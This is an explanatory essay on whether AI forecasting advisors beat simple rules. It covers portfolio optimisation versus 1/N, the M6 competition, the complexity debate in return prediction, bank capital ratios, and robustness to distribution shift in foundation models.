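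In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz described investing as a trade-off between expected return and risk. Let w be the list of amounts that an investor puts into each asset and μ the list of expected returns above a safe interest rate. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each asset's return and a measure of how each pair of assets moves together. The portfolio then has an expected return of w′μ and a variance of w′Σw, and the investor looks for the w that maximises

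w′μ − (λ/2) w′Σw

where a larger λ means a stronger dislike of risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives μ = λΣw, so the best weights are

w = (1/λ) Σ⁻¹μ

Mean-variance optimisation sets portfolio weights in proportion to the inverse covariance matrix (Σ⁻¹) times the expected returns (μ). These weights are exactly right if the investor knows μ and Σ.

The trouble is that investors have to estimate them. Take two funds that are equally volatile and have a correlation of 0.9. The formula divides the money between them in the ratio

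(μ₁ − 0.9μ₂) : (μ₂ − 0.9μ₁)

If both funds have an expected return of 5 percent, each gets half the money. If the investor overestimates the first fund's return by one percentage point, the ratio of the holdings becomes 1.5 to −0.4. The investor then puts 136 percent of the money into the first fund and pays for the excess by selling borrowed shares of the second, known as selling short. Because the funds move almost in step, betting on one against the other appears nearly free of risk.

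An error of one point is small for financial data. If yearly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 percent, their average over T years has a standard error of 20/√T percentage points. That is 4 points with 25 years of data, and reducing it to 1 point would take 400 years. Daily prices help to estimate variances, but they don't help much with the average, because the average growth rate over a period depends only on the first and last price. In the example, the estimated gap between the two funds would have a standard error of about 1.8 points after 25 years, so a false gap of one point would be common.

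*Portfolio optimization vs equal weight* explains that an optimiser that doesn't account for noise in past returns moves money into assets that did well by chance. In 1993, Chopra and Ziemba estimated that errors in expected returns cost a typical investor roughly ten times as much as errors of the same size in variances.

### The 1/N rule and its critics

The 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets, needs no estimates at all. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared it with 14 optimising models on seven data sets. Several of the models were designed to reduce the effect of estimation errors. The comparison used three measures:

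- the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation
- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the safe return that an investor would accept in exchange for the risky portfolio
- turnover, which is the amount of trading the method requires

None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures. Using figures typical of US shares, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the optimising models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

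This is one of the best-known results in favour of simple rules, but it has little to do with radical uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the true averages and covariances stay the same for centuries. The 1/N rule does better because its variance is zero, just as the regional average beat the hospital's own five days of records. Changing markets would hurt the optimisers further, since old returns would become misleading before enough new ones had accumulated.

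Kritzman, Page and Turkington defended optimisation in a 2010 reply. They argued that it had done badly because researchers used average returns from short recent periods, typically five or ten years, which no sensible investor would take as a forecast. When they used longer histories or assumed plausible returns, optimised portfolios usually beat 1/N. One such assumption is that all assets have the same expected return. The optimiser then doesn't use past average returns and only minimises variance, which is easier to estimate than expected returns. Because this version of optimisation uses less information, its success supports part of the case for simplicity.

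In 2011, Tu and Zhou mixed 1/N with an estimated portfolio:

weights = (1 − δ) × (1/N weights) + δ × (estimated weights)

In the two-fund example, a δ of 0.2 turns the extreme 136 and −36 percent into 67 and 33 percent. Tu and Zhou chose δ from the data and found that the mixtures generally outperformed the estimated portfolios alone and, in most cases, 1/N. Another compromise is to use the assets' volatilities but ignore their correlations, which *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) recommends as a good balance between using some information and limiting errors. If one fund has a volatility of 10 percent and another 20 percent, weighting them by the inverse of their variances puts 80 percent of the money into the first.

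These replies count against premise 5, because they suggest that an AI advisor can do better by starting from 1/N and adjusting it cautiously than by adopting it outright. The rule also doesn't specify which N assets to include. That choice is important, because an equal split among ten technology shares is a very different investment from an equal split among ten national stock markets.

### The M6 competition

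The sixth Makridakis competition tested investors live from March 2022 to February 2023. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers chose 50 large US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. Every four weeks, teams could submit a portfolio and a forecast of the probability that each asset's return would fall in each fifth of the 100, from lowest to highest.

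The benchmark portfolio was 1/N, and the benchmark forecast gave every asset a 20 percent chance of landing in each fifth. The organisers scored forecasts by adding up the probabilities from the lowest fifth upwards and averaging the squared gaps between these running totals and those of the actual result, so lower scores are better. The benchmark scores 0.24 when an asset ends in the top or bottom fifth and 0.08 when it ends in the middle fifth, and it averages 0.16 overall.

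Of the 163 teams that took part for the whole year, 38 (23.3 percent) beat the benchmark forecast, and 47 (28.8 percent) beat 1/N on return relative to risk. Only 11 teams did both, and their forecasts were at most 2.2 percent more accurate than the benchmark. Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* that 28 percent of teams earned more than 1/N before any adjustment for risk. The 1/N portfolio gained 0.5 percent, and the average team lost 2.4 percent.

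How well teams forecast had almost no correlation (0.04) with how well they invested. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024), which describes a simple averaging method that came fifth in the combined ranking, suggests why. Individual stocks are more volatile than funds, so they land in both the top and the bottom fifth more often. A forecaster can use this to beat the benchmark forecast, but not to make money, because it doesn't show which stocks will rise.

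M6 is weaker evidence for 1/N than the percentages suggest. Fifteen teams had simply copied the benchmark, and 39 made one submission at the start and never updated it. The prizes went to the top few places, which rewards unusual bets more than steady returns. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, also tested whether the teams differed in skill. Even if every team and the benchmark had the same expected return relative to risk, differences as large as those in M6 would arise about 93 percent of the time. Luck may therefore explain both the best teams' results and 1/N's finish ahead of most teams.

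The choice of assets mattered as much as the choice of weights. Over the same period, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by 4.4 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 fell by 9.1 percent. About 69 percent of the teams beat the S&P 500, so an advisor that used that index as its simple rule would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the teams.

### The virtue of complexity

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, make the boldest case against simple models in finance. They prove, under certain assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations can do better. Double descent, in which error falls again once parameters far outnumber observations, partly explains this.

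In one test, Kelly and colleagues predicted next month's return on the US stock market from 15 variables, such as interest rates, inflation and last month's return. They created 12,000 new predictors by taking the sine and cosine of thousands of random weighted sums of these variables. They then fitted a regression with 12,000 weights to only the latest 12 months of data. Over most of a century of past data, investing more when the forecast was high would have earned a significant return beyond what came from holding the market.

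Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows what this model does. When a regression has more predictors than observations and fits the data perfectly, its forecast is a weighted sum of the past returns it was fitted to, here the last 12. The weights depend on how closely the 15 variables in each past month resemble today's. With thousands of random predictors, the similarity between today's values x and those of k months ago is approximately

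exp(−2 × squared distance between xₜ and xₜ₋ₖ)

Interest rates and most of the other variables change slowly, so the latest months are nearly always the most similar to the current one and get the most weight. In calm periods the distances between months are small, so the weights are larger. The model's positions therefore follow recent returns and are larger when its variables are steady.

Nagel wrote down a simple rule that does the same thing:

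position = 0.05 × (1/average variance of the 15 variables) × (12rₜ + 11rₜ₋₁ + … + 1rₜ₋₁₁)/78

Here rₜ is the latest monthly return. The simple rule's return beyond the market was 3.7 standard errors above zero, compared with 2.4 for the complex model. Once Nagel accounted for the simple rule's returns, about two-thirds of the complex model's extra return disappeared and the rest was not significant.

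Nagel also tested whether the complex model had learned to follow recent returns because that was profitable, by altering the historical returns so that losses tended to follow gains. A model that learned from the data should have reversed its bets or stopped betting, but the complex model kept betting that recent returns would continue, and lost money. In Nagel's view, its success on the real data was therefore a coincidence, because it would have followed recent returns whether or not that was profitable.

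In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the recent criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from its effective complexity, which is lower when a penalty or the fitting procedure constrains the parameters. Kelly also works for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm, and so has a professional interest in the question.

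The distinction weakens the claim that the model's performance came from its 12,000 parameters. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* with an intercept, a constant that lets the model forecast an average return even if its predictors are useless. They chose the penalty on the weights afresh each month, using only data available at the time. The model behaved as if it had about 2.5 parameters, and its forecasts were close to the average of the last 12 monthly returns. Even without a penalty, the model did about as well as that average. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

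| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Invest according to the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 predictors, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Guo and colleagues also replaced the predictors with values from randomly chosen other periods, which removed any information about next month's return. The model with the real predictors did worse than about two-thirds of the scrambled versions.

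The table gives users of simple rules reason for caution too. In 1974, the 12-month average would have looked like a well-chosen rule, with more than 40 years of good results. Over the next 46 years, it did much worse than holding the market. Premise 2 depends on having a way to choose rules that will keep working, and a long record was not enough here.

The dispute is less settled for predictions about many stocks at once. *Complexity for the Pricing Kernel* (2025) uses a neural network to generate up to hundreds of thousands of investment factors from 130 characteristics of US companies. Out-of-sample performance improved as the number of factors grew. Nagel thinks part of the same criticism applies, but accepts that a model can learn more from a short period when it compares thousands of companies, just as the M5 winner learned from thousands of Walmart products. Complex models are probably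 more useful for choosing among stocks than for deciding when to own them.

### Language models as investors

A language model can read news and company reports as well as prices, so it might find information that purely numerical models miss. Testing this on past data is difficult because the model may already have learned what happened from its training text. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that a model trained on text up to 2025 has already read about the rise of the chip maker Nvidia in the 2010s. If researchers ask it whether to buy Nvidia in 2012, a good answer may come from memory, and leaving later data out of the prompt does not prevent this.

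One solution is to train models only on text written before a cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year, using about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each time, and found that knowledge of later events inflated language models' apparent ability to predict returns. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* proposes a correction that needs less computation. It estimates how far the model's memory favours each answer and subtracts that from the answer's score. However, a model trained on so little text is much weaker than the leading ones, and nobody can be sure that the correction removes all of the memory's influence.

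Long tests have been discouraging even with this unfair advantage. In 2025, Li, Kim, Cucuringu and Ma tested language-model trading strategies over about two decades and more than 100 stocks. They found that most of the outperformance earlier researchers had reported from short tests on a few stocks disappeared. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

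Researchers can avoid the memory problem by using only returns from after the model's training cutoff. *StockBench* (2025) did this for four months of 2025 and found that most language-model agents struggled to beat buying and holding the same stocks, though several did better. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) used language models to extract information from stock analysts' reports. The resulting portfolios performed better after the models' cutoffs than over the whole sample. This is good evidence that memory does not explain the result, though the later period lasted less than a year.

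Such short periods can establish very little. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of roughly 1/√T, or about 1.7 after four months and 1 after a year. It would take 16 years for a true ratio of 0.5, about the same as the US market's, to be two standard errors above zero. Developers replace their models far sooner than that. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in these tests, but their records since training are even shorter. An advisor's trading record will therefore almost never be enough to decide whether it should trust its own judgment over 1/N.

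### Bank regulation and strategic behaviour

Unlike viruses, which do not respond to forecasts, banks can respond to the rules that regulators apply to them. A bank can change what it owns or how it reports its assets in order to pass a test. The test may then stop predicting which banks will fail, because its use has changed the relation between what it measures and bank failure. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

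Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer. They measure it in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital / Σ (risk weight × asset)

Suppose a bank has €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets, so its leverage ratio is 4 percent. Of the assets, €80 billion are highly rated mortgage securities with a risk weight of 20 percent, and €20 billion are business loans with a risk weight of 100 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are therefore €36 billion, and its risk-weighted ratio is a healthy-looking 11 percent. If the bank exchanges the loans for more of the securities, that ratio rises to 20 percent. But a 4 percent fall in the value of its assets would still wipe out its capital, and in 2008 many highly rated mortgage securities fell by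 much more.

In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that regulation had become too complex for an uncertain world. The international Basel rules for bank capital had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant rather than by solving equations. Among about 100 large banks, they found that the simpler leverage ratio, measured before the crisis, predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio.

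Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, turned this idea into a fast-and-frugal tree for spotting vulnerable banks. Any bank with a leverage ratio below about 4 percent gets a red flag, whatever its other figures. For the rest, the tree uses a measure of capital based on the bank's market value, then its borrowing in wholesale markets and its ratio of loans to deposits. The tree did about as well as regressions that combined all the indicators. Aikman and colleagues also found in simulations that simple methods of setting capital requirements can beat complex ones when data are limited and extreme losses are relatively common.

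All the failures came from one financial crisis, so the banks in the sample were not independent tests of the tree. The leverage ratio had a more limited advantage in other studies. In *Predicting bank failures*, Xi Yang examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. A supervisor of small banks would lose information by deferring to the leverage ratio alone.

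Evidence suggests that banks manipulated the complex rule. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor of failure in some conditions, but that reported risk weights fell after regulators allowed banks to calculate them with their own models. They fell most at banks with little capital, which had the most to gain.

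Banks can exploit a simple rule too. A leverage ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan, so a bank close to the limit can seek higher profits by swapping the bond for the loan. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, looked for this effect in a large sample of EU banks and concluded that a leverage requirement leads the banks it constrains to take slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than makes up for it.

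Basel III uses both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, compare this to packing a coat, sunscreen and a helmet for a ski trip, because each requirement protects against a different danger. Each ratio also limits how far a bank can exploit the other. Suppose the minimum is 3 percent for the leverage ratio and 8 percent for the risk-weighted ratio, and a bank has €4 billion of capital. If it buys only securities with a 20 percent risk weight, the risk-weighted rule would let it hold €250 billion of them, but the leverage rule limits it to €133 billion. If it makes only loans with a 100 percent weight, the risk-weighted rule limits it to €50 billion, although the leverage rule would allow €133 billion.

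## Does scale overcome distribution shift?

Most of the complex models that lost to simple rules in flu forecasting, medicine and finance were trained on one narrow kind of data. Premise 3 of the argument for deference is that simple rules keep their advantage at larger scale, but it concerns models trained on far more than one narrow kind of data.

The hope that scale will overcome distribution shift combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that broader training data leave fewer cases outside what a model has learned. The second is that larger models lose less accuracy on the cases that remain outside. The third is that a pretrained model can adapt to new conditions from the evidence in its prompt, without retraining. Breadth of data and model size can vary separately, since a small model could be trained on outbreaks in a hundred countries and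 a huge one on a single city's winters.

### Effective robustness

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. A model that is more accurate on an ordinary test usually does better on a changed one too, so its accuracy after a shift doesn't show whether it copes unusually well with change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

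ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed one. The function β gives the accuracy that standard models with the same acc₁ typically reach on the changed test. For example, researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure. A typical model that scores 75 percent on the old test scores about 63 percent on the new one. A model that scored 75 percent on the old test and 69 percent on the new one would have an effective robustness of 6 points.

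Taori and colleagues compared 204 models and found that most techniques meant to make models robust didn't help with natural changes in photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it didn't always work. Several models trained on a billion Instagram photos scored 1.5 points above the baseline on the rebuilt test, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored slightly below it.

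The following year, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) extended the comparison to satellite images, wildlife photos and other data, using more than 3,000 trained models. In most cases, accuracy after the shift followed ordinary accuracy almost exactly. Larger models and larger samples of the same data did better on both tests, but their effective robustness stayed near zero. Tissue slides from different hospitals were an exception. Models that were 95 percent accurate at their training hospitals scored anywhere between 50 and 95 percent at a new one, so the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting failure.

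OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned to match 400 million images from the web with their captions, and it could classify ImageNet photos without training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that the gap between accuracy on ordinary and changed tests was up to 75 percent smaller for CLIP than for models trained on ImageNet. When OpenAI trained a classifier on ImageNet using CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, but average accuracy on the changed tests fell slightly. Tuning a model to one dataset can therefore remove some of the robustness it gained from broad training.

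CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photos, then trained models on the same photos with either captions or plain labels. Using captions made no difference to robustness. The variety of the training images explained nearly all of CLIP's gain in robustness, and adding more images of the same kind did not contribute.

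Varied training data helps only if it includes something like the new case. CLIP recognised just 88 percent of the handwritten digits in a classic test set, and logistic regression on the raw pixels did better. Almost no images of that type had been in CLIP's training data. Its developers wrote that the method relies on the hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution", and called this naive. But the comparison is weaker evidence for simple rules than it seems, because the regression had trained on labelled digits from the same collection, and an advisor facing a new situation would have no such examples.

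### Do larger models lose less?

Whether size helps beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy seems to depend on the task. In text search, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that performance on unfamiliar data improved steadily with model size, but more slowly than on familiar data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found no benefit from larger standard classifiers on the hospital slides or on bird photos with misleading backgrounds. On satellite images, only the first step up in size helped.

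*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) made small changes to the inputs of models that answer questions about images. Larger models switched more often both from wrong answers to right ones and from right answers to wrong ones. An average score hides this because the two kinds of switch partly cancel out. Together, these results only weakly support the idea that making a model larger without changing its training data protects it in unfamiliar conditions.

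### Learning from the prompt

Adaptation from the prompt is a different mechanism, because the model can use information that did not exist when it was trained. *TS-ICL* (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026) describes a forecasting model that works this way. Given the history of a series, the model treats each past time and its value as a training example and predicts future values without changing its parameters. It learned to do this from about two million real and artificial series, including some with abrupt changes of regime. In principle, it can react at the first large error, as a filter does after seeing many jumps in the rate of drift.

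The speed of this adaptation matters to an advisor. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a rule for a simplified version of the transformer, the usual architecture of language models. The largest shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so doubling that shift takes four times the capacity. The number of extra examples the model needs grows with the square of the shift. If a mild change in an epidemic required ten extra days of data, a change three times as large would require 90, by which time the wave might be over. Tests on 21 pretrained models matched the general trends but not the exact formula, and very deep models gained less than it predicts.

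### The break-even study

Time-series forecasting allows a more direct test of premise 3, because pretrained models compete there with simple rules. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, asked how much data a classical method needs before it catches up with a model that has never trained on the series in question. They used six pretrained models, with 2.4 million to 311 million parameters, and four classical methods:

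- repeating the last seasonal cycle
- exponential smoothing
- ARIMA, which predicts from a series' own recent values and errors
- gradient-boosted trees

For each of 30 data sets, they trained the classical methods on the most recent 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the training data and tested every method on the last fifth of the series. The break-even point n* is the smallest training size at which the best classical method's error is no larger than the best pretrained model's.

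The pretrained models had lower errors than the classical methods at every training size on 16 of the 30 data sets. On six others, the classical methods overtook them with at most 5 percent of the data, and on the remaining eight they needed 20 percent or more. The table shows some of the results. Each error is divided by the average error, on the training data, of a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle.

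| Series | Best pretrained model | Best classical method, all data | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| US macroeconomic indicators | 0.638 | 0.594 | 21 months |
| Exchange rates | 1.742 | 1.615 | 91 days |
| COVID-19 deaths | 1.381 | 1.316 | 25 days |
| Hospital records | 1.218 | 0.831 | 25 months |
| Flu-like illness | 1.767 | 2.760 | None |
| Pedestrian counts | 0.381 | 1.291 | None |

The six early wins for classical methods were on macroeconomic indicators, exchange rates, river flow, weather, solar power and wind power. Most of these series move smoothly with little noise, and a simple extrapolation was the best classical method on all six. This fits the mathematics of a drifting level, where the latest value is hard to beat as a forecast if drift is large compared with noise. But a smooth series can be quite predictable from one step to the next, so these results don't fit the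 idea that simple rules win wherever the world is unstable.

The eight later cases are harder to interpret. On four of them, including COVID-19 deaths, the break-even point is just the smallest training size at which Jerome and Simon could fit a classical method, so there were no earlier classical forecasts to compare with the pretrained models. The pretrained models' advantage in the first weeks of such a series was that they could forecast without fitting anything, which the recency heuristic can do too.

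Picking the best method in each group after the fact also favours the group with more varied methods. ARIMA was the best classical method on 11 data sets, repeating the last cycle on seven, and the other two on six each, so nobody could have picked the best one for every data set in advance. The pretrained model with the lowest average error scored 0.88 across the 30 data sets, compared with 1.41 for repeating the last cycle and 1.64 for ARIMA. A few difficult series dominate these averages, but a forecaster who had to use one method for everything would probably have done better with a pretrained model.

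Jerome and Simon then trained a random forest to predict which of the three groups a series would fall into, using features that are easy to compute: its length, the strength of its seasonal pattern, its noise and the persistence of its values. It classified 40.0 percent of the data sets correctly, while always guessing the most common group, in which pretrained models win throughout, would have been right for 53.3 percent. It identified none of the six early wins for classical methods. Jerome and Simon therefore recommend a trial on 5 to 10 percent of the data, except for short seasonal series, where they suggest starting with a pretrained model.

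This study is useful, but its design helps the pretrained models in some ways and hurts them in others. The software limited seasonal cycles to 24 steps in exponential smoothing and ARIMA, so neither could represent a 52-week year, which may partly explain their large defeat on weekly flu-like illness. The study also averaged large collections of related series into a single series, so the boosted trees could not pool data as the M5 winner had. On the other hand, the pretrained models included Chronos-Bolt and the first Moirai models, both of which have successors. Jerome and Simon also did not measure how much each series changed between training and testing, so the results are more about ordinary forecasting than about shift.

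The data sets were also public and well known. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail when goals or hidden assumptions change.

### Newer models on newer data

*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) reduces that problem by using two recently recorded series, vehicle counts at a Romanian junction and Poland's electricity supply. It also uses the price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The six models tested include Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0.

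When forecasting Polish electricity 12 hours ahead, the best pretrained models had an error of about 4 percent, compared with 14 percent for ARIMA and 13 percent for a running average. Those baselines were weak because none repeated the value from the same hour of the previous day or week, the obvious simple rule for electricity. On the S&P 500, pretrained models had no advantage one day ahead. A random walk with drift, which is the recency heuristic plus a small trend, had an error of 0.79 percent, and the two best-known newer models had errors of 0.80 and 0.82 percent. A year ahead, the better pretrained models had an error of 8.3 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the random walk, but the data contain only about 30 separate years for testing this.

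The forecasts also differed greatly in how well they expressed uncertainty. Each model gave intervals that should have missed 20 percent of outcomes. In second-by-second forecasts of traffic half an hour ahead, the intervals from Google's TimesFM missed 93 percent. The miss rates for Chronos-2 and another model, TiRex, were always within six percentage points of the 20 percent target on that series. A pretrained model can therefore give a good central forecast with a range that is far too narrow, much as many COVID-19 forecasting teams did.

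*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer win over a simple rule. Its models predicted hourly electricity prices in Texas over 29 months with an average error 38 percent lower than a rule based on past prices. The firm Macrocosm ran the test, and two of its researchers are coauthors of the report. The models can also use known facts about the future, such as planned promotions. On 30 tasks where such facts were available, supplying them raised one model's skill score by 6.3 points. A rule that repeats an old value cannot use this information, which may be the most important kind when conditions have changed.

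### Weather records and gene experiments

AI weather models learn from decades of weather data and match or beat physics-based forecasts on many standard tests. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked only at heat, cold and wind beyond anything in the training years. For these events, the European weather centre's physics-based model was more accurate than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all lead times. The AI models underestimated how many records would occur and how extreme they would be, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

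The AI models in that comparison date from 2022 and 2023, so their successors may do better. The winning model solves the equations of fluid motion on a supercomputer, so it is not a simple rule. It does well on new extremes because those equations still hold at record-high temperatures. The result therefore favours knowledge of what stays the same over patterns in past data, and the recency heuristic contains very little of either.

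In another weather experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model on data with all strong cyclones removed (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). Those versions could not forecast the strongest storms. But when the team removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model had some skill at forecasting the strongest storms there, presumably because it had learned from storms in other basins. The best argument for training on everything is that an event without precedent in one place may have precedents in another.

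Biologists found limits to that argument when predicting how cells respond to changes in their genes. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five pretrained models and two other deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. None of the seven predicted the effect of changing two genes together better than a baseline that added the effects of changing each gene alone. If activating gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale, and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts that activating both will raise it by 1.5.

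Other researchers replied in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) that common error measures reward a model for predicting the average response, because most genes barely react to any one change. They found that learned models beat the average on measures that give more weight to the genes that do react. Beating the average is easier than beating the sum of known effects, so the two papers are compatible.

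Ahlmann-Eltze and his coauthors also found that pretraining on large collections of undisturbed cells hardly improved predictions, but pretraining on data from other experiments that changed genes did. Officials who ask what a quarantine will do face a similar problem, because even vast records of what happens when nobody intervenes may contain little about the effect of intervening.

### New games with fixed rules

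ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests adaptation more directly than forecasting contests do. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and goal by acting. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this shows whether a system can adapt to "unknown unknowns" without earlier exposure.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best leading model scored 0.50 percent, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official set-up, according to The Decoder. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one adapted to OpenAI's software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand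 it invented.

The same model produced the two different September scores. In the standard set-up, it carried forward only the notes it selected, while in the adapted one, the software preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. An advisor's ability to adapt therefore depends on how much of its own experience it can keep, as well as on its size.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI models can only repeat what they have learned, although later models may have had practice on similar games. But a game that is new to the player still has fixed rules. The player can try a move, see the result at once and start again, and the designer has made sure that a solution exists. In March 2020 the virus was new, and the rules were also changing as governments closed schools, people stayed at home and doctors altered their treatments. Each change took weeks to show up in the data,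 and nobody could replay the month to see what a different policy would have done.

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) draws a similar distinction between two meanings of "open". AI researchers usually call an environment open when an agent faces a series of fixed worlds that resemble one another, while economists call it open when new events appear that have no statistical relation to past ones. ARC-AGI-3 would test the economists' kind of openness better if its rules changed without notice halfway through a game. Even then, the agent would get faster feedback than most governments do.

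### The neglect of unknown unknowns

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) argues that the problem lies in how researchers define learning. Standard methods assume that a model will be used in conditions like those it was trained in. Optimising under that assumption can make a system more fragile, because safety margins look like waste. An aeroplane that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly more efficient on normal flights, but it has no reserve if it is diverted. Developers also release many copies of one model, so a rare condition that makes one copy fail can make them all fail at once.

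Their main example is a system that decides which mushrooms to eat. It has learned to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. Then a new species appears whose measurements fall between those of known types. The system will classify it as edible or deadly, but the sensible choice is to leave any unknown mushroom alone. They add that recognizing a new case isn't enough, because the right response depends on the situation.

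They contrast this with evolution, which involves no assumption about the future. It keeps producing varied organisms, and those that cannot cope die out. European zebra mussels thrived in the American Great Lakes, which their ancestors had never encountered. Some evolved behaviour is very simple. Toads, for example, try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, a rule similar to the heuristics Gigerenzer studies.

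The comparison overstates evolution's robustness, because people notice the species that spread and overlook the many that die after arriving somewhere new. That robustness also belongs more to the whole process than to any one organism, and a health ministry cannot let a thousand advisors fail in order to find one that copes. Still, the argument is right that minimising average error differs from avoiding ruin, and this difference is also the reason for using maximin.

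Lehman and colleagues accept that scale has worked remarkably well for ordinary situations and that the failures of current models are "a moving target". They cited an earlier ARC test as a kind of task that language models had failed until recently because it was so unlike their training data. Models have since improved a lot on that test.

Those who think scale helps reply that general reasoning can supply what past data lack. The mushroom system fails because it has only two measurements. A language model was trained on warnings against eating unidentified mushrooms, so it can give the right advice about a species no one has described by applying a general principle to a new case, as people do. The forecasting systems that roughly match superforecasters on questions about one-off events are further evidence, because most of those questions have no series of past values to extrapolate.

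An advisor can also look for more evidence before it answers. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose that language models choose questions and searches by how much uncertainty they would remove:

information gain = H(before) − average H(after)

H is the entropy, which for a yes/no question is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. If a mushroom is as likely to be poisonous as not, the entropy is 1 bit. A test that is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the mushroom is poisonous, would reduce the entropy to about 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. An advisor that compares such gains can decide whether to ask for a photograph, a laboratory test or neither.

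However, the calculation requires probabilities for the possible answers, which the advisor lacks under radical uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that a language model gives some probability to every sequence of words, so it treats even an event that nobody has listed as a rare possibility. But that probability may be far too small and, like the label "other" in a diagnosis, it doesn't help anyone to act.

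### Which shifts scale helps with

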